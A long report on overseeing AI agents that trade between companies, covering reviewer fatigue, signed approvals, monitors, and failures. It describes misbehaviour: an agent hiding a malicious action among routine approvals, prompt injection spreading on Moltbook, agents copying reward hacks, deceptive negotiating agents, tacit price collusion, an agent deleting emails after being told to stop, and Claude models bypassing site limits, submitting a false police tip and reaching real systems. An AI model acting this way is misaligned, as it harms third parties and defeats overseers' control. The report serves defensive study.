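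Sending every action to a person for review may be less safe than sending only some. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the software sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of all actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Turan didn't test on people. The 64% figure also isn't a suitable target for a purchasing department, because two-thirds of the actions in the set counted as dangerous.

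The simulation suggests how another company's agent could exploit a tired reviewer. A selling agent could ask for 50 trivial confirmations and then slip in a higher price. In Turan's model, a malicious action hidden among 50 routine ones succeeded 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, but never when it sent only 26%.

### How often people approve without checking

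Most approvals seem to get less than four minutes of careful checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

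Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a purchasing manager spending the company's money.

Reviewers do better when they can see more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about email, documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent builds a file from raw invoice rows and asks to send that. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the person needs to know where the data came from. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

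| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

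Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each display. Reviewers at work would probably do worse than these volunteers, since unsafe requests are much rarer there and people stop expecting them.

In the earlier example, software sends five of the day's six harmful actions to a person. At these rates, a reviewer with the best display would approve about one of the five, so about two harmful actions a day would go ahead, including the one that software didn't send. With the short description, nearly four would go ahead.

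People who set rules in advance may still leave most decisions for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user requested. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those a language model flagged. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

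The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. They received about 11 approval requests each, fewer than the 18 in the group that decided on everything. But they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in that group and 46% in the group with the language model. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everybody allowed. However, 17 of the 23 rule-setters who were asked also let it read private messages. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

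Many users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some cases involved both.

### Getting more out of each approval

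A company can test whether its reviewers are checking proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that contain serious mistakes. Software blocks these proposals before they can take effect. If the purchasing manager misses eight of 20 planted orders, the company knows that its approval point is weak. Response times are quicker to collect than the results of planted tests. People who decided on every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each, which is too little time to compare an order with a quote.

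*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so that they can still recognise mistakes. For example, a purchasing manager who hasn't ordered a bearing in two years may forget what the code 2Z means and miss an error in an agent's order.

Asking people for fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure vigilance alone. Still, it seems better to show the purchasing manager the whole deal once, with the seals, price, freight and cancellation terms, than to ask about each separately.

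The manager should also be able to correct a proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands the action to a person, who can change its details before it runs. It also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to move from approving actions to supervising the agent, which works only if they can interrupt it in time to prevent damage.

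### An approval that another company can check

Suppose the manufacturer requires a person's approval for any freight booking above €1,500. The buying agent passes its authority to the selling agent, which passes part of it to the carrier's delivery agent. If either agent fails to pass on the approval rule, the carrier may accept a €1,900 booking that nobody at the manufacturer has seen.

Under R10, the last of Reece's requirements for delegation between companies, the rule requiring a person's approval must be passed on as part of the delegated authority. The selling agent may tighten the rule, for example by lowering the threshold to €1,000, but can't remove it. A booking system that doesn't recognise the rule must refuse the booking.

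The approval also has to cover one exact action and work only once. Reece doesn't prescribe a method, but the freight booking could go like this:

1. The delivery agent asks the carrier's system to reserve a truck for €1,900. The system finds the approval rule in the agent's authority and pauses the booking.
2. The manufacturer's approval software shows the purchasing manager the route, the date, the price and the company that will pay.
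3. The manager approves, and the software signs those details with a key that none of the agents can use.
4. The carrier's system checks the signature with a public key it has already stored, and compares every detail with the booking.
5. The system accepts the booking and marks the approval as used.

If the delivery agent changes the price to €1,950, the comparison fails and the system refuses the booking. The refusal must leave the approval unused. Otherwise, a hostile agent could use up the manager's approvals by sending nearly correct bookings. If the connection fails after the carrier accepts, the carrier has to check whether it already reserved a truck before anybody tries again.

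No outside project has yet reported fully meeting R10, although Reece maintains an implementation said to cover all ten requirements. Two outside projects, the EMILIA Protocol and OASNT, tie each approval to an exact action and accept it only once. Neither includes the approval rule in the delegated authority, and Reece suspects that current formats can't express it. OASNT keeps the rule in the receiving company's settings, so the carrier would decide when the manufacturer's staff must approve an action.

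Even a complete implementation couldn't prove that the manager read or understood the booking details. The signature proves which details the software was supposed to show, but proving that they appeared on the manager's screen takes separate evidence. The testers who let 86% of dangerous commands through could have signed each of those commands. If the agent can log in as the manager, the carrier can't tell whether a person approved anything.

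### Signed purchases in payment systems

Payment companies are building something similar for agents that shop. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a signed record of what a buyer authorised an agent to do, which the buyer, the merchant and the card issuer can consult in a dispute. If the buyer is present, the record confirms that they approved the shopping cart. If the buyer is absent, it gives the merchant enough information to judge whether to ask for further confirmation. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) now also supports "Human Not Present" payments. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* explains that the agent makes these purchases alone, under instructions the user approved earlier.

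An approved cart comes close to R10, because the buyer agrees to one particular purchase. A payment with no human present relies on a limit the buyer set in advance. The manager might authorise "4,000 bearings for at most €30,000" on Monday and know nothing about the order the agent places on Thursday.

The designs also differ in who decides when to ask a person. R10 lets the manufacturer set a rule that the carrier must follow. Verifiable Intent leaves that decision to the merchant, which wants the sale but may be cautious because of the risk of a dispute. R10 also covers actions that involve no payment, such as sending the pump drawing.

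Neither payment design is a finished standard. Google and Mastercard have contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for passkeys. In April, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication and a plan to develop specifications for agents' payments. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as a foundation that the group will evaluate and develop.

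In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still needed to establish verifiable human authorisation. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing its own framework for sharing what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

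### Spending limits, delays and stops

A spending limit works even when nobody is paying attention, but it has to cover totals as well as single orders. If only orders above €10,000 need approval, an agent can buy €27,000 worth of bearings in three orders of €9,000 without asking anybody. A daily limit on total spending would prevent that. Spending limits don't protect information such as the pump drawing.

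A cooling-off period lets a company withdraw from a deal free of charge for a short time. The supplier might accept the bearings order at 10:00 but wait until 14:00 before booking the truck. In A2A, the selling agent should leave the task in the "working" state until then, because nobody can cancel a completed task. The supplier has to hold stock it may not sell, and might charge for that. If the carrier then adds its own four-hour period, the total delay is eight hours, so it makes sense for both periods to end at the same time.

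Four hours would be enough for the manager to spot a wrong part number in the confirmation, but it wouldn't help when the pump order falls through on 10 March, 16 days after the manufacturer ordered the bearings. When an agent sends data, the delay has to come before the file leaves the company.

A stop mechanism should work without the agent's cooperation. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and continued after being told to stop. The program around the model can enforce a stop by refusing to carry out any further action, whatever the model produces. Revoking the agent's access tokens also makes other companies refuse its new requests.

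Neither step halts work already under way elsewhere. Under A2A, the manufacturer would have to ask to cancel each open task, and any request may fail. The three firms could instead agree on one stop message that pauses all work on an order, and name a person at each firm who can act on it. They would also need to decide which half-finished steps to complete. For example, if a truck is already on the motorway, letting it arrive may be cheapest.

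### AI systems that watch agents

An AI monitor can check all 600 actions a day without getting tired. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the check, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

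Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data each file came from, so it can recognise the raw invoice rows in the auditor's file. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When software also blocked the actions the monitor flagged, one agent's rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

A monitor that finds one problem may still miss most of the damage. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a university lab that used six agents. The lead researcher had decided against installing a tool, and an oversight agent told the main agent to stand down. Six hours later, the researcher forwarded an article about the tool for discussion and then wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking". The main agent treated this as permission to install the tool.

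Within 12 minutes, the agent had installed 107 unauthorised components, overwritten the registry of its own skills, added a system-wide package and attempted a command that needed administrator rights. The researcher noticed and wrote "Stop", and the agent halted. About 18 hours after the incident began, the oversight agent found the system-wide package in a routine review and removed it. It missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a forensic review found only days later.

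No software enforced the decision not to install the tool, which existed only as a message. A simple block on installing software would have prevented the damage, which the researcher noticed late and the oversight agent mostly missed. The incident involved one lab and models that are no longer current, but a delay in noticing damage would matter more between companies. An agent that takes 600 actions in an eight-hour day takes 15 in 12 minutes, and each could be an order or a file that its owner can't take back alone.

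Like a human supervisor, the manufacturer's monitor can check everything the buying agent does, but only the messages that the selling agent sends.

### When the people in charge want different things

So far, only the purchasing manager has given instructions. In practice, a finance director may want the cheapest bearings while an engineer wants the most durable. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025), short for Human-AI Agent Decision Alignment, proposes an architecture for handling such differences. Each person with a stake in a decision gets an agent whose permissions match that person's role. A controller agent passes requests between the agents, and a table lists who is accountable for what.

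Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta built a prototype around a bank's loan decisions. The business manager can change the goal of the model that approves loans, and a data scientist can retrain it. An auditor can look up the reasons for a single decision, an ethics manager can restrict the use of certain data, and customers can complain.

They tested it with scripted role-play and 36 simulated dialogues, using a model trained on a public set of 614 loan applications. In the script, the business manager asks for fewer loan losses, and the data scientist adds customers' postcodes to the model. The system offers the manager an extra manual check, but the manager is in a hurry and approves the new version at once. A customer later complains that postcodes can reflect income, and the ethics manager has them removed. So even in a script written to demonstrate the system, the approval step did not catch the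 problem before a customer complained.

The trial showed that the prototype could pass requests to the right role and record the changes. It covered only one decision tool and two kinds of conflict, and it didn't test heavy loads or whether real managers and customers would use the system well. It also didn't test an emergency stop, although Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta list the lack of reliable kill switches among the problems that motivated their work.

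Every agent in the trial, including the customer's, was also subject to the bank's controller. For the bearings order, the manufacturer, the supplier and the carrier would first have to agree on whose controller to use. If each kept its own, they would need a way to settle conflicts, for example when the manufacturer wants to hold a shipment that the supplier wants to send.

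## What goes wrong when agents of different companies interact?

The mishaps in the bearings order are invented, but real agents have failed in similar ways. Researchers observed most of these failures in simulations, where one team ran every agent. The evidence from deployed systems comes mainly from a social network for agents and from tests of AI models that reached other organisations' computers.

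### Harmful instructions in messages

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model mistakes text it reads for an instruction, as when a hidden instruction made the buying agent overpay for bearings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that a single malicious message could spread through a whole network of agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, a buying agent could pick up an instruction from one supplier's quote and repeat it in messages to ten other suppliers.

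Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post messages and read each other's. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, collected 19,802 posts over 72 hours and found that 506 (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them. In 59 duplicate posts, one account asked readers to upvote the message and follow another account.

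These were attempts, and Riegler and Gautam didn't measure how many agents obeyed. Riegler said in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from the researchers' institute, Simula, that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave that way, so the count doesn't show that agents invent such attacks. Some posts may not have come from agents. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people could also post through scripts, and Moltbook only added a test to verify agents in early February.

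The security company Zenity Labs measured how agents responded to Moltbook posts that linked to a website it controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 agent installations had visited the site. The Decoder reports that each visit meant an agent had read a post and followed the link on its own. It adds that posts with a story worked, while crude injections didn't, so many of the 506 attempts may have had little chance of success.

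Following a link is also a much smaller step than carrying out a harmful instruction. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused more than 14 variations of a tester's request to pass malicious instructions on to other agents.

Verified identities would help Moltbook trace an attack to the person behind an account, and message records would show how it spread. Neither would stop a genuine supplier's agent from passing on an instruction it had picked up elsewhere. Limits enforced by software outside the model are better protection. A buying agent that can only open approved suppliers' websites couldn't have visited Zenity's site, whatever it read. Riegler and Gautam's count doesn't measure how well such limits work, because it doesn't compare agents with and without them.

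### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without anyone planning an attack. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 simulated experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

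In most of the experiments, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions. These are some of the results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model behind about 80% of the agents:

| What the agent could see before submitting | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
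| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments with different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from 4% to 94% is too large to explain that way. Agents seem to have cheated partly because they treated acceptance of their code as permission to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anybody else's work. A teammate's code also shows how to cheat, which may be why many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

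Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Nothing was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

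Whether an agent cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a company shouldn't rely on choosing the right model. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Agents from different companies rarely share code, but they may share a booking system. Suppose a carrier's booking system wrongly rejects any pallet over 400 kg. A supplier's agent needs to ship a 424 kg pallet of bearings, so it enters 399 kg and gets the booking. Other suppliers' agents that can read the bookings can see that a false weight works. If they do the same, the carrier may overload a truck.

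The carrier could weigh each pallet before confirming the booking, much as Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. It could also give honest agents a way to report the 400 kg fault before anyone exploits it. Early warnings worked well in Vaid's tests. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. The experiments didn't test hidden checks, or whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop others from copying it.

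Knowing which company runs each agent would help the carrier find the supplier that entered the false weight, but it would have made little difference to what the agents copied.

### Bad deals and false claims

Agents can make bad deals without anybody lying. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a simulated negotiation between two agents based on Claude Sonnet 5. The item cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer, so any price in between would have benefited both. The seller asked for 70, the buyer offered 32, and the seller came down to 55. The buyer accepted, although it would have lost 13.6 at that price. Software outside the agents blocked the trade, so neither side earned anything.

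That safeguard, a simple limit set in advance, prevented the loss but couldn't produce the better price. The buyer may have accepted because the negotiation allowed only four messages. If so, a longer negotiation might have saved the deal.

In another conversation from the same work, a buyer based on GPT-5.1 relied in its private reasoning on a false claim about the seller's cost. The real cost was 22.4, less than any of the buyer's offers. The seller, based on Claude Sonnet 5, refused a final price of 26 that would have made both sides better off. Individual conversations like these can't show how often agents fail this way.

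Companies have an incentive to train their agents to earn more from bargaining, which can make the agents less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested language models from several families as they bargained over goods such as rice, using a separate model with complete information to judge their honesty. Training an agent to earn more made it a stronger negotiator but less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains below those of untrained agents.

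An agent may also deceive because its principal told it to. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a seller's agent has private instructions not to reveal a car's faulty transmission unless necessary. A monitor in the experiment can alert the buyer's agent before its next message. Between real companies, such a monitor would need evidence, for example an inspection report, that the seller may not want to provide.

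Records are most useful against false claims about earlier promises. An agent called Claudius runs Anthropic's office vending machines, negotiating with employees and ordering goods from outside vendors. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that an employee tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying it had already promised a discount. Claudius was a deployed agent, but the customer was an Anthropic employee rather than another company's agent.

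This trick would have failed if Claudius had needed to find a signed record of the promise before honouring it. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs instead added a second agent, a "CEO" that negotiates prices with Claudius. That could prevent an excessive discount, but it doesn't establish whether anybody promised one. Identity checks wouldn't have helped, because Claudius could have correctly identified the employee and still accepted the claim.

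### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers raise their prices without exchanging messages, as the two selling agents did in the earlier example. An agent may keep its price high because it predicts that its rival would match any cut, which would leave both with lower profits.

Fish and colleagues tested this with agents based on GPT-4. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the simulation with DeepSeek-V3.1. Two sellers' agents set prices for 300 rounds, seeing each other's past prices but unable to communicate. Garra compared the results with two benchmarks:

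- The competitive price was 1.473. At this price, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.
- The monopoly price was 1.925. This would give the two sellers the highest combined profit.

Garra ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit. With the first prompt, which stressed avoiding anything that could undermine profits, average prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs. This fell to 29% with the second prompt, which encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales. DeepSeek's prices were less extreme than GPT-4's and exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5% of runs even with the first prompt.

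Fish and colleagues also found evidence that concern about price wars helps cause the high prices. They rewound some simulations and added such a concern to an agent's notes. When they ran the simulations again, the agent chose significantly higher prices.

Small technical choices can also affect whether agents compete on price. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where sellers offer identical goods, so competition should push prices close to cost. Agents that set one price per round from a full history of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. When both sellers' agents instead worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of possible prices, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who examined only the model and the prompt could miss this difference.

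These markets are simpler than the market for bearings. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. It also notes that pricing by language models is too recent for large-scale public data to exist. Most studies cover only two sellers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which collusion was harder with more sellers.

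*Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations. The study found that margins rose when both firms in a local market adopted the software, but not when only one did. It seems reasonable to expect similar effects from language-model agents in markets with two dominant suppliers, but less so in markets with twenty.

An online marketplace can also exploit buyers' agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers each learned, without any agreement between them, to exploit shopping agents' biases, which harmed consumers. If a buying agent tends to choose the first listing, for example, the marketplace can sell that position, and the supplier that buys it can charge more. The manufacturer can test for this bias by showing its agent the same listings in a different order.

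Identity checks and approval points do little to prevent collusion, because the agents are genuine and a sales manager may approve a price because it is profitable. Price records from several sellers can reveal collusive pricing but don't prove that the sellers intended it.

Changing the agents' incentives works better, at least in simulations. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but didn't remove the problem. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, even under the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Adding another active seller lowered prices most. *Institutional AI* proposes public rules for the whole market and tests them in simulation. A single manufacturer can't impose damages on its suppliers' market, but it can often invite another supplier to quote.

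### Accidents on other organisations' systems

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

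*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Both organisations had a record of the tip all along, but the police didn't know to look for theirs and Anthropic didn't find its own for ten weeks.

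Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

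Token checks don't help if an agent has another way in, such as the saved password in the earlier example, so a supplier should also test whether an agent can reach its price list without a token.

Requiring approval before any form submission could have prevented the false tip, and Anthropic could have done this without the police's cooperation. If Claude had identified itself to the website, the police could have blocked it or known whom to contact. Neither measure has been tested on this case. Anthropic instead stopped giving its internal evaluations live web access, which prevents such accidents but isn't an option for a buying agent that has to reach suppliers.

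Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that earlier incidents began when a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard these incidents were to find. A search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

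The two companies could have agreed to check for an internet connection before every test, for example by trying to open an outside web page. A written rule that the environment must be offline wouldn't have been enough, because Anthropic already believed the environment was offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automated check that looks for unexpected internet access during a test. If it finds any, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

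Instructions about scope can fail even when everyone knows a system is online. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary business agents. Restricting the connection to the simulated network would have been safer than relying on the model to stay within it.

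### Which measures have been tested

The measures from the earlier sections protect against different failures, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Failure | What could prevent it | What could reveal it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful instruction spreads | Software limits on each agent's actions | Message records that identify the sender | Moltbook studies measured attacks and responses, not this protection |
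| Agents copy a cheat | Early warnings and hidden checks | An audit of accepted work | Vaid tested warnings in simulations, but not hidden checks |
| An agent accepts a loss-making price | A limit enforced outside the agent | A comparison of the deal with the principal's limits | A safeguard blocked such a trade in *Who Should Know What?* |
| An agent believes in a promise nobody made | A required search for a signed promise | Records of earlier negotiations | Claudius's loss shows the need, but wasn't a test of this remedy |
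| Prices rise without an agreement | Expected damages or another seller | Price histories from several sellers | Garra tested both remedies in simulations |
| An agent submits an unwanted form | Approval before submission | Agent identification and the website's records | Anthropic removed live web access instead |
| A test reaches the internet by mistake | A connection check by both companies | Automated checks during the test | Anthropic now uses automated checks |

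Every remedy with a measured result in this table was tested in a simulation run by one research team. None of the tests used verified agent identities or required separate companies to combine their records or agree on a stop. The results therefore give some support for limits and warnings, but very little for the cross-company systems that the drafts propose.

A manufacturer that wants to act now should probably start with spending limits and approval points, because it can enforce them on its own agent.

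### Do these experiments apply to real companies?

A sceptic could object that most of these agents had artificial incentives. Vaid's agents faced a test that honest code could never pass. The used-car seller was told to hide a fault, and the pricing agents had no customers to lose. By contrast, a bearings supplier that cheats may lose a contract worth far more than one order, and its managers can correct its agent or switch it off.

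Some of the experiments support this objection. Prices fell when Garra added expected damages, which suggests that simulations without legal consequences exaggerate the danger. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates bargaining between a buyer and a supplier, cautions that its results on how agents divide the gains reflect behaviour under its particular prompts. Vaid's 94% is not a forecast of the share of suppliers' agents that will cheat.

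But a contract mainly deters people who know they are breaking it. Nobody at Anthropic wanted to send the police a false tip, and the testing partner had no apparent reason to leave the environment online. The buyer that accepted a price of 55 for something worth 41.4 acted against its own interests. Two companies can both be honest and still read "deadline" differently. Even Vaid's agents had explicit instructions not to cheat.

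Contracts also don't cover everyone an agent can affect. The Philadelphia police hadn't agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests, just as the carrier has no contract with the pump manufacturer. A penalty also does little to correct a mistake during a job if neither the agent nor its supervisors recognise it.

The objection is therefore strongest against the rates of deception and collusion, which depend heavily on incentives and prompts. It is much weaker against accidents and misunderstandings, some of which have already happened outside simulations. Companies could estimate how common these are by running trial orders and counting wrong deliveries, unauthorised commitments and unexplained changes per 1,000 orders. If they found none in 1,000 independent orders, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

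## What can an independent auditor establish?

The manufacturer could hire an outsider to run those trial orders, but most audits on sale today examine something narrower. An auditor can examine how a company manages its AI, how one agent behaves, or how several companies' agents behave together. Each of these calls for different evidence:

| What the auditor examines | Evidence needed | Access needed | A fault the auditor might find |
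|---|---|---|---|
| A company's management processes | Policies, risk assessments and records of past problems | The company's documents and staff | Nobody checks the selling agent's mistakes |
| One agent's behaviour | Test results, logs, and the agent's exact version, tools and permissions | The running agent or an identical copy | The selling agent obeys an instruction hidden in an order |
| The combined system | Trial orders that pass through every company, with records from each | All the companies' agents and logs at the same time | Two agents turn one order into three |

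The supplier can give an auditor access to its own offices and agent. An audit of the combined system also needs the consent of the manufacturer and the carrier.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and a company's management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An auditor would check, for example, whether the supplier has put somebody in charge of the selling agent, assessed what could go wrong and set up a procedure for correcting mistakes. Certification is voluntary and separate from the conformity assessment that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

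Accredited bodies carry out the certification, so an outside organisation also checks the auditors. The audit firm Schellman says it was the first firm accredited for this standard by ANAB, a US accreditation body.

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) points out that the standard applies to management and doesn't prescribe how the technology must be built. A supplier could therefore hold the certificate while its selling agent confuses rubber seals with metal shields in one order out of 50, as long as the supplier follows its procedures for finding and correcting such errors. The certificate is still useful to the manufacturer, because a supplier with those procedures is more likely to fix the agent.

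According to Kang and colleagues, ISO's technical standards cover separate qualities, such as data quality or the robustness of a neural network, but don't specify how to maintain them across several interacting components. ISO is developing new standards for multi-agent systems.

### AIUC-1 and one agent's behaviour

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the manufacturer wants to know, because it includes tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the scheme in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

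According to Schellman, the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, certification begins with AIUC helping the vendor fix gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then tests the agent in production for made-up answers, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful output. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

The full audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls.

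Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that a certified company receives a certificate, a badge for its website and an audit report with the test results. The manufacturer should ask for the report. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. A supplier could get certification for the agent that answers product questions and leave out the one that takes orders.

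Certified vendors include Fieldguide (2026), which announced in May that its agents for accountants and advisers had passed. Schellman also assessed UiPath, which makes automation software. A bearings supplier would probably buy a certified agent from such a vendor and connect the agent to its own stock and price data. The vendor's audit may not have covered those connections.

The scheme has conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also tests agents it has just helped fix. The vendor chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

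AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. That incentive is weaker for mistakes that never lead to a claim, such as a wrong delivery that the supplier quietly replaces.

### Why two certificates don't cover one order

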